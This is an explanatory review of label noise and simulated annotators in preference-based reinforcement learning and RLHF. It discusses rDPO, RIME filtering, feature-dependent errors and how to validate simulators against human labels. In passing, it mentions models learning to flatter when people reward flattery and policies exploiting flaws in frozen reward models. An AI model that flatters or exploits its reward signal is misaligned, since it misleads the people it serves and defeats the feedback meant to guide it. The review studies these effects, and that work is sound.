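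The proof covers simple policies, in which the log-probability of an answer depends linearly on fixed features. For a large network that sees each pair once, the formula's loss on a single label falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in that label, because the subtracted term keeps growing. Only contradictory labels on similar pairs stop this, and they may not do so if the network can memorise individual pairs.

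In experiments on film reviews and chatbot dialogues with added flips of the preference labels, rDPO performed better than plain DPO and label smoothing. In Afzali and colleagues' test, however, rDPO did not prevent the bias towards long answers.

### How RIME filters suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues' *RIME* tries to find the wrong labels instead. Before any labels arrive, the simulated robot explores, and an artificial reward pays it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this artificial reward, which gives it a better starting point than random weights. After every batch of new labels, the program does the following:

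1. Compute each label's loss under the current reward model, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the option marked as better.
2. Compute a threshold, −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs. Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.
3. Keep every label whose loss is below the threshold.
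4. Reverse every label whose loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means that the model gave it a chance of less than one in a thousand.
5. Drop the rest, and retrain the reward model on the kept and reversed labels.

If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives the right option a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A reversed label on such a pair has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)). When ρ is small, this is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2, the first two terms of the threshold. With ρ = 0.3, correct labels have losses up to 0.3 and reversed ones have losses above 1.35, so a threshold between these values separates them perfectly.

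The two ranges stay separate only while ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. At ρ = ln 2, the model gives some correct option a probability of one half, so the guarantee applies only if the reward model already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly. The third term of the threshold makes the filter lenient early in training, when the model is still far from doing so. Even later, the filter can catch a wrong label only if the model gives the correct option a clearly higher probability, because on a close pair, right and wrong labels both have a loss near 0.69.

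RIME did better than methods without a filter on most tasks with constant flips. Its main sweep understates the damage from errors, however, because Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels once the flip rate reached 20%, and on one task quadrupled it at 30%. A separate test with a fixed number of labels gives a clearer picture:

| Task | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 30% flips, twice the labels |
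|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (reward) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped (reward) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press (success) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

By the flip-rate formula, going from 20% to 30% flips requires 2.25 times as many labels. Doubling the labels recovers most but not all of the loss in each row, about as expected. Pre-training the reward model also helped. On Walker with 30% flips, plain PEBBLE scored 431, compared with 457 when only the filter was added and 483 when only the pre-trained reward model was added. RIME, which has both, scored 741.

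Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics background to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels per method without knowing which method had produced a clip. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips. If every label had had the same chance of being flipped, 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four clean ones on close pairs. The students' disagreements therefore probably fell mostly on pairs where a wrong label does little harm, or reflected a different but workable idea of a backflip.

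### Errors that depend on the pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on what the annotator sees. They set 10% to 40% of labels wrong, using several rules for choosing the pairs:

- **Similarity.** The annotator errs more often when two clips look alike. One version compares the recorded states and actions directly, and another first compresses them with a neural network.
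- **Feature size.** The annotator errs when the clips differ greatly in some feature, such as the force in a robot's joints.
- **Reward gap.** The annotator errs on the pairs for which the learner's own reward model predicts the smallest gap.
- **Hybrids.** The program scores pairs by a weighted mixture of the reward-gap rule and one of the others.

The results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show how much the choice of pairs can matter. These are average rewards over five runs with 40% wrong labels:

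| Which pairs get wrong labels | RIME | PEBBLE (no filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips, compared directly | 270 | 231 |
| Similar clips, compared after compression | 212 | 239 |
| Clips with different joint forces | 114 | 135 |
| Smallest predicted gap | 2 | 188 |
| Similar clips with a small predicted gap | 0 | 280 |

RIME's filter helps when labels are flipped at random. When the errors fall on pairs with a small predicted gap, RIME learns nothing, while PEBBLE still makes some progress. RIME fails here because the wrong labels have losses near 0.69, so the filter cannot distinguish them from correct ones. It may also discard correct labels that contradict what the model has already learned from the wrong ones.

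This pattern is much weaker on the other robots. The paper reports that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final averages in its tables give lower shares. Across the seven feature-dependent errors that all four methods faced, RIME was not the best in 24 of 28 settings on HalfCheetah, 13 of 28 on Walker and 8 of 28 on Quadruped. Losing to at least one of three other methods is also a weak form of failure. RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE in 54 of the 84 settings. A filter built for constant flips can therefore fail badly, but on this evidence it helps more often than it hurts.

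Li and colleagues also compared feature-dependent errors with random flips for RIME itself, and the feature-dependent errors gave a lower reward in 65 of 96 comparisons. Each random-flip average comes from five runs and is used in eight comparisons, so a lucky set of runs shifts all eight in the same direction. The mixture of feature size and reward gap also has an advantage, because they chose its weights separately for each robot and error rate after trying several.

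The reward-gap rule is an implausible model of a person and works better as a stress test of a filter. Annotators don't know the learner's current predictions, and early in training those predictions are a poor guide to which clips are really close. The rule also reverses every label below its cut-off, so the simulated annotator is always wrong on those pairs, while a person who cannot tell two clips apart would guess right half the time.

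Labels from real models trained better policies than randomly flipped labels in some cases and worse ones in others. When the smallest of three vision-language models compared pictures of a pole balanced on a cart, it got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on nearly identical pictures. The policy trained on these labels scored −201, while one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate scored −2,237. But for the two larger models, which made few errors, random flips at matching rates gave slightly better results. Those comparisons used single runs.

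### A formula that conflicts with its own assumption

Li and colleagues assume that the error function is symmetric, so that the chance of a wrong label does not depend on which clip comes first. Their formula for feature size does not meet this condition. If Δ is the average size of the feature in the first clip minus that in the second, the chance of an error is

N = σ(β · log(1 + |Δ|) · sin(Δ)).

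The text calls the last factor a sign function, so "sin" is probably a misprint for "sign", which is +1 or −1. The conflict arises with either function. Swapping the clips turns Δ into −Δ, which reverses the sign of the whole expression in the brackets. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the chance of an error changes from N to 1 − N. With the sign function, β = 1 and Δ = 3, the annotator is wrong 80% of the time when the clip with larger forces comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second.

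If the order is random, these two cases average to exactly 50% for every pair, whatever β is. The formula as printed would give labels with no information, not error rates of 10% to 40%. The experiments must have included some other step, and the description of the results, in which pairs with big differences get flipped, suggests that the program ranked pairs by |Δ|. Anyone who wants to reuse the idea needs a symmetric rule, such as

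e(A, B) = ½ · [1 − (1 + |Δ|)^(−β)].

The probability of a wrong label is 0 when the clips have equal forces and approaches one half as the forces diverge. With β = 1 and Δ = 3, it is 37.5% whichever clip comes first. The experimenter can adjust β to reach the intended share of wrong labels.

### Circular tests

If the simulator makes exactly the errors that the learner assumes, the test is circular, and the learner's success shows mainly that the mathematics works.

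Partial versions of this are common. Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model with Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers and tested it on simulated flips. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a constant flip rate and add flips to their data at a constant rate. Their proofs take the rate as known, though they suggest tuning it in practice. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison at 30% flips, one rival method discards up to 30% of the labels, the same share that was flipped.

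The filter in Gao, Alon and Metzler's study keeps only pairs on which the Bradley-Terry model is confident. This improved results when label errors followed the Bradley-Terry model or came from random noise added to the scores. It did not help when labels were flipped at a constant rate, since those errors are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. But the filter computes its confidence from the same true reward that produced the labels, and someone with access to that reward could relabel every pair correctly. The experiment shows that discarding close pairs can improve results despite the loss of data, but it doesn't show that a filter without access to the true reward could identify those pairs.

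Li and colleagues give a similar upper limit for their method, which drops the labels most likely to be wrong. The method outperformed RIME on Walker when they gave it the share of wrong labels and specified that the errors fell on similar clips. They acknowledge that knowing the kind of error is a strict assumption.

To avoid circularity, the experimenter can vary the assumed errors and the actual errors separately. For rDPO the effect of a wrong flip rate is easy to calculate. If the labels favour A with probability p′ and the learner assumes a flip rate ε, it fits the preference

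(p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the true preference for A is 80%. If no labels are flipped but the learner assumes 10% are, it fits a preference of 87.5%. It also treats any preference above 90% as a certainty and sets no limit on the gap between the two answers. If 20% of labels are flipped and the learner still assumes 10%, the labels favour A 68% of the time and the learner fits 72.5%. Both fits rank the two answers correctly, so a wrong flip rate mainly distorts the size of the gaps. Assuming the wrong kind of error can be worse, since no choice of flip rate ε removes a length bias.

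A useful grid therefore varies the learner's assumption along one axis (no errors, 10% flips, 30% flips) and the annotator's behaviour along the other (constant flips, Bradley-Terry draws, a length bias, errors on similar pairs). Cells where the two match show the best case, while the remaining cells are a better guide to what would happen with people.

### When the assumed human model is slightly wrong

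Every assumption about people is at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much small mistakes affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a very small bias, if chosen adversarially, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. However, they also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model lowers the maximum possible error in the reward. They also checked these results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

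The Bradley-Terry model illustrates how a small error in a learner's model of people can cause bounded errors in some cases and unbounded errors in others. The learner infers the gap between two options from how often people choose the better one. Mistaking a 50% choice rate for 51% changes the inferred gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.7, and the effect of a one-point mistake grows without limit as choices approach certainty. But if all the probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, a one-point mistake never changes the gap by more than about 0.11. In this example, the error is bounded as long as people's choices keep responding noticeably to the size of the gap. This favours including close pairs in the data, even though annotators mislabel them more often.

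Chan and colleagues used simulated planners to test how much a wrong model of the planner harms reward inference. One learner was given each planner's bias, while another always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than changing the planner's bias did. In one grid world, a short-sighted planner walked to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one. More demonstrations from the same planner would only have increased the learner's confidence in that estimate.

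## Testing whether the simulator stands in for people

To find out whether results from a simulated annotator would hold for people, an experimenter has to collect human labels on the same task and compare. There are four things to compare, in rising order of strength:

1. Labels. The simulator picks the same option as a person about as often as a second person would.
2. Errors. The simulator's wrong labels fall on the same kinds of pairs as people's and favour the same features.
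3. Learning curves. A policy trained on simulated labels improves, stalls and declines at the same points as one trained on human labels.
4. Rankings. When several training methods compete, they finish in the same order with simulated and human labels.

Researchers mostly use simulators to choose between methods, so how the simulator ranks those methods matters most to them. The ranking is also the most expensive result to check, because they have to train every method on human labels as well.

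### Why a simulator can pass one test and fail the next

In the quality-and-length example, suppose people make no random errors but favour length with b = 0.32. An oracle annotator, which ignores length, and a simulator with b = 0.73, more than twice the people's bias, each agree with people on 90% of pairs. Label agreement therefore cannot distinguish these two simulators.

Matching errors do not guarantee matching learning curves either, because the experimenter usually compares errors on answers from the starting model. If people favor flattery and the simulator doesn't, the comparison will miss this difference when the starting model rarely flatters. Training on human labels then rewards the few flattering answers, and the model flatters more and more. Training on the simulated labels doesn't have this effect, so the two learning curves diverge.

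The results of Li, Kethireddy and Das on the simulated running robot illustrate the last step. With 40% wrong labels, PEBBLE earned almost the same reward whether the errors were random or fell on clips that looked similar after compression. If people made the second kind of error, a simulator with random flips would seem to reproduce their effect on PEBBLE almost perfectly. But RIME beat PEBBLE with the random errors and lost to it with the others, so the simulator would recommend the wrong method. (With only five runs per average, this is an illustration and not proof.)

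A simulator can also fail an early test of label agreement and still pass a later test of policy performance. In a study with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar true rewards, while the simulator never did. Yet policies trained on the two kinds of ratings performed only slightly differently. Poor label agreement therefore gives someone choosing a method reason to doubt a simulator, but not enough reason to reject it.

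### Labels: replacing one person on a panel

Raw agreement with people is hard to interpret, because people also disagree with each other. *AltRA-Test* uses that disagreement as the yardstick. It checks whether a panel of annotators stays about as consistent when a language model takes one person's place:

1. Collect at least three human labels for each of about 100 items, and one label from the model. Different people can label different items.
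2. Draw items at random with replacement, and draw three human labels for each.
3. Compute the panel's agreement, R, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.
4. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and compute the agreement again.
5. Allow a loss of 0.1 × (1 − R), which means that disagreement may grow by a tenth.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times. The model passes if the loss stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions.

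The allowance is large where people disagree a lot. If two people agree on 66% of pairs, R is 0.32 and their flip rate is 22%. Given enough items, a model whose errors are independent of theirs could pass with a flip rate of up to about 31%. If people agree on 90% of pairs, they flip about 5% of labels, and the model's limit is 7%.

The standard test is also poorly suited to studying label noise, because it accepts a model that is more consistent than people. In the example with 66% agreement, adding an oracle annotator to the panel would raise R from 0.32 to 0.48, and the oracle would pass. *AltRA-Test* also has an equivalence version, which fails a model that changes agreement by more than the allowance in either direction. The allowance here is about 0.07, so the oracle would fail. This version is the better choice for experiments that need a simulator with human-like noise.

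To validate the test, *AltRA-Test* applies it to simulated annotators. Each one gives the correct label with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws a label at random, in proportion to label frequency. The random label can be correct, so η is higher than the flip rate. Simulated models that were less noisy than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Noisier models passed less than 5% of the time.

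Further simulations add biases. For personal bias, the program makes each annotator lean towards certain labels. When an annotator errs, this leaning accounts for two thirds of the probability. For shared bias, the program chooses one wrong label per item in advance, and annotators who err pick it at least half the time. Noisier models still rarely passed under shared bias, whether or not they had the bias too.

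These biases differ from a preference for long answers. A comparison between two answers has only two labels, so leaning towards a label means favouring whichever answer comes first or second. The shared wrong label is the one that favours the worse answer. If people and the model both overvalued length with b = 1, they would agree with each other while getting a quarter of labels wrong, so the model would pass. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with people.

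On real data, 18 language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Random labels start to pass when agreement (R) falls below 0.1, so *AltRA-Test* recommends a minimum of 0.2. This makes the test less useful for preference labels, because agreement was below 0.2 in most of the data sets that compared generated outputs. A model can also pass with a mixed group of people but fit some of them poorly. On a data set of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, four models passed with the whole group, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

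### Errors: judgments that depend on more than total reward

The oracle and most noisy simulators start from the total reward in each clip. People often judge clips by something else, and adding random errors to the total does not reproduce their judgments.

When Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare robot clips, most of them sometimes preferred the clip with the lower total reward, even though the interface displayed each clip's total as a tiebreaker. A clip can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. A validation study should hide the total reward, because showing it makes human labels more like the oracle's.

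Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret. A clip's regret is the amount of reward that its actions give up compared with the best possible actions. The rule for choosing is otherwise the same as before:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(regret(B) − regret(A))).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so an oracle annotator labels them a tie. Most people would prefer the first clip. The second clip leaves the robot four steps further from the goal than it needed to be, so its regret is 4, while the first clip's is 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips to make this point.

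Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's preferences better than total reward did, and that assuming people judge by regret led to better learned rewards. They left tests with deep neural networks to later work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward remains appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler. It also makes a simulator simpler to build, because computing regret requires working out the best possible behaviour from every state, which is easy in a small grid world but hard for a walking robot.

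The two rules give the same preferences when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and each action has only one possible result. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the difference between the rules matters mainly for short clips of robots and games.

Regret still assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to make mistakes would prefer the longer road, even if the clip shows the car driving along the cliff without trouble. They therefore replace the best possible behaviour in the regret rule with the behaviour the annotator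 expects from the agent.

They tested whether such expectations affect labels by showing people a video of a simulated car before asking for their preferences. One group saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015).

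The effect was small, and the group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues excluded 121 of 259 participants, 113 through attention and quality checks and 8 at random to make the groups equal in size. They used only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that expectations can shift preferences, but it does not provide a number an experimenter could put into a simulator.

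A separate simulation varied how often an agent moved at random in a grid with a cliff and how often the simulated annotator assumed it did. When half of the agent's moves were random, an annotator who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who assumed a perfect agent. The correct belief gave the highest return at three of the four noise levels, but assuming a perfect agent worked better when 10% of moves were random.

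These beliefs matter for validation because they can change during an experiment. An annotator who watches a robot improve may come to trust it with riskier behaviour, and could then label the same pair of clips differently in the last round than in the first. A simulator that applies one fixed rule cannot reproduce this change.

### Learning curves: oracle labels against 50 people per pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed comparison of learning curves. They taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one set of policies on human labels, one on oracle labels and one on the task's own reward.

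The robot first explored for 10,000 steps without labels. Metcalf and colleagues then collected labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000, and continued training until step 500,000. In every round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they could not tell. The researchers used the majority's answer as the label and dropped pairs that most people could not judge. Each policy learned from 100 labels per round, or 1,000 in total.

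The table gives normalised returns, where 1 matches the policy trained on the task's own reward. In each cell, the result with human labels comes first and the result with oracle labels second:

| Task | After one round of labels | Average up to step 190,000 | Average from step 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
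| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Human labels did better than the oracle's after the first round, matched them on average while labels were still arriving, and did worse after the last round. The first round is the fairest comparison because people and the oracle labelled the same clips. After that, the policies behaved differently, so the clips differed too.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. The first clips showed mostly aimless movement, and people often called them equal, while the oracle never declared a tie. It always preferred one clip, however small the difference in reward. This fits the *B-Pref* results, in which an annotator that declared ties sometimes beat the oracle on a four-legged robot. (The running figures in the first column say little, since a policy trained on the true reward has probably barely learned to run by that point.)

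The labels matched less well than the early returns. In the first round, the crowd's majority agreed with the oracle on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest difference in returns. A human tie presumably counts as a mismatch, so these figures understate how often people and the oracle agreed about which clip was better.

The later gap is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people are less able to guide the robot once both clips look nearly right. But agreement between people rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, which the researchers elsewhere interpret as a sign that the task became easier. The gap also opened after labelling stopped, so the policies may have exploited flaws in reward models that nobody was correcting any more, as happened in the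 Atari experiments with frozen reward models.

People may also have agreed on a goal that differs from the task's reward. The robot that learned to walk from human labels sometimes had both feet off the ground, which technically makes its gait a run. All the returns in the table measure the task's reward, so they would not reflect it if a policy satisfied people in some other way.

A fixed flip rate would not reproduce this pattern, in which policies start ahead of the oracle, draw level and then fall behind. A fixed rate makes labels less informative than the oracle's by the same factor in every round, so the simulated policies would normally trail the oracle from the beginning.

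Setting a new flip rate in each round from human agreement would make the simulator match the experiment less well. The formula for two labels converts a kappa of 0.1 to a flip rate of 34% and a kappa of 0.45 to 16%, though the conversion is rough because people had four options. A simulator built this way would get more accurate during training, so its gap to the oracle should narrow, whereas the gap in the experiment widened.

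Independent flips would also have almost no effect on these labels, because each label is the majority of 50 answers. Even if every person flipped 34% of their answers, the majority would be wrong on only about 1% of pairs. The differences between the human labels and the oracle's must therefore come from something the 50 people shared, such as how they used ties or what they considered good walking. The study also provides little evidence about training on labels from a single person, whose random errors would not average out.

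Metcalf and colleagues tested an oracle, not a noisy simulator. A simulated annotator with an equality threshold might have matched people better in the first round, but nobody has run that comparison on these data. The ten runs behind each average all drew their human labels from the same 200 pairs per round, so they do not show how much the results would vary with another crowd.

Training the reward model on the pairs where people agreed most did not help overall. With the 100 first-round pairs that had the highest agreement, returns were 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. The return for running was slightly higher, at 1.08 against 1.01. High-agreement pairs are mostly clear ones, so selecting them probably removes the close pairs and ties that help the reward model learn which gaps are small. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement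 gave the worst results on all three tasks.

*PRISM-X* (2026) separates two ways a simulated chatbot user can differ from a real one: how it judges conversations and what conversations it produces. These differences become mixed after the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' experiment. In one condition of *PRISM-X*, a simulated user ranks four conversations that a real person had with different models. In the other, it holds its own conversations with the four models and then ranks them. If a simulated user matches people only in the first condition, it judges conversations much as they do but produces different ones.

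### Rankings: crowd labels against scripted labels

Metcalf and colleagues used one learning method, so they could not test whether a simulator ranks methods correctly. They point out that earlier human studies also tended to test only the method they introduced. *AlpacaFarm* compared rankings, but only four of its methods learned from preference labels.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Uni-RLHF*, between labels from about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics and scripted labels based on each task's reward. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, used it to score a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, and then trained policies on the scored data with three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). The reward model was either a small standard network or a transformer, which can give some moments in a clip more weight than others.

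These are average scores over nine data sets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, where 100 is expert performance:

| Algorithm and reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, standard network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, standard network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, standard network | 50.9 | 50.1 |

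The best combination with scripted labels is fifth of six with crowd labels. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.37, but it rises to 0.90 without that combination. A researcher using only scripted labels would therefore have ranked the other five in nearly the same order as with crowd labels, but chosen the wrong combination as best. The scores come from three runs per data set, so chance may have contributed, although a drop of 23 points is large.

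The standard network may have had an unfair advantage with scripted labels. It models an annotator as adding up the reward at every step, which is how the scripted annotator works. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer does better with crowd labels because it captures key events in a clip, as people do. If so, this is another case of a simulator built on the same assumptions as the learner. This explanation does not account for IQL, which did better with the standard network under both kinds of labels.

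Crowd labels sometimes produced better policies than scripted ones. In three simulated driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the hand-designed reward. That reward combined eight terms, including penalties for collisions and lane changes, and may have described good driving imperfectly. Crowd labels had the higher average in each of five Atari games, but the differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong were smaller than the variation between runs.

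Yuan and colleagues filtered the crowd labels before using them. They showed the crowdworkers examples labelled by experts and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on an expert-labelled sample. In one driving task, the full procedure brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The filter removes many of the errors that a noisy simulator is supposed to imitate, so the study compares scripted labels with carefully checked human ones. The rankings might differ more with unfiltered labels.

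Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence that they can stand in for people than agreement with people is. *EIBench* (2026) uses simulated users to rank language models by how well they handle other people's emotions. Rankings from two simulators of different model families had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by human judges. Part of the gap came from details that people penalized more than the simulators did, such as one model's tendency to write an inner monologue mid-reply.

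### Are simulated labels good enough?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter. They add that conclusions about final performance may not carry over to people. Their claim about developing and testing methods goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they compared labels, not methods. The *Uni-RLHF* scores partly support it, since most of the ranking stayed the same when human labels replaced synthetic ones.

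In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that synthetic feedback should be a core part of evaluation because it is cheap and allows fair, systematic comparisons. They also argue that it is not sufficient on its own, because real annotators get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task and take anywhere from seconds to minutes to answer. The paper cites no study that measures how much fatigue or distraction affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, so an experimenter cannot yet simulate either at a realistic strength.

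*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar position on simulated users of software agents. It compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, varied less, and often gave higher ratings. The paper still considers simulators valuable for repeatable experiments and broad comparisons, but argues that any claim about real users needs separate evidence from people.

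These positions are compatible because they concern different claims. If removing one part of a method halves the true reward under several kinds of simulated error, that part probably matters with people too. But a claim that a method works with human feedback has to be tested with human feedback. Close comparisons between two methods are harder to judge, and TD3BC's fall from first place to fifth is a good reason to run at least the leading candidates on human labels before declaring a winner.

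### A validation checklist

The checks below run from least to most expensive, so an experimenter can stop and repair the simulator before paying for the later ones. Repeat and rewording tests can help set the simulator's errors before these checks begin.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Have at least three people label each of about 100 pairs. | Agreement corrected for chance is below 0.2, so there is little common judgment to imitate. |
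| Put the simulator in one person's place on each pair. | The panel's agreement falls by more than the allowance because the simulator is too noisy or judges something else, or rises by more than the allowance because it is too consistent. |
| Sort human and simulated labels by quality gap, length, position and subject. | People choose the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the simulator in 50%, or people declare ties on close pairs and the simulator never does. |
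| Repeat the last two checks on pairs from late in training. | The simulator matches people on the early pairs only. |
| Train one method on each kind of label, and have people grade both policies as well as measuring the true reward. | One policy keeps improving after the other has levelled off or started to decline. |
| Train several methods on each kind of label, including one whose assumptions differ from the simulator's. | The winner with simulated labels loses with human labels by more than the variation between runs. |
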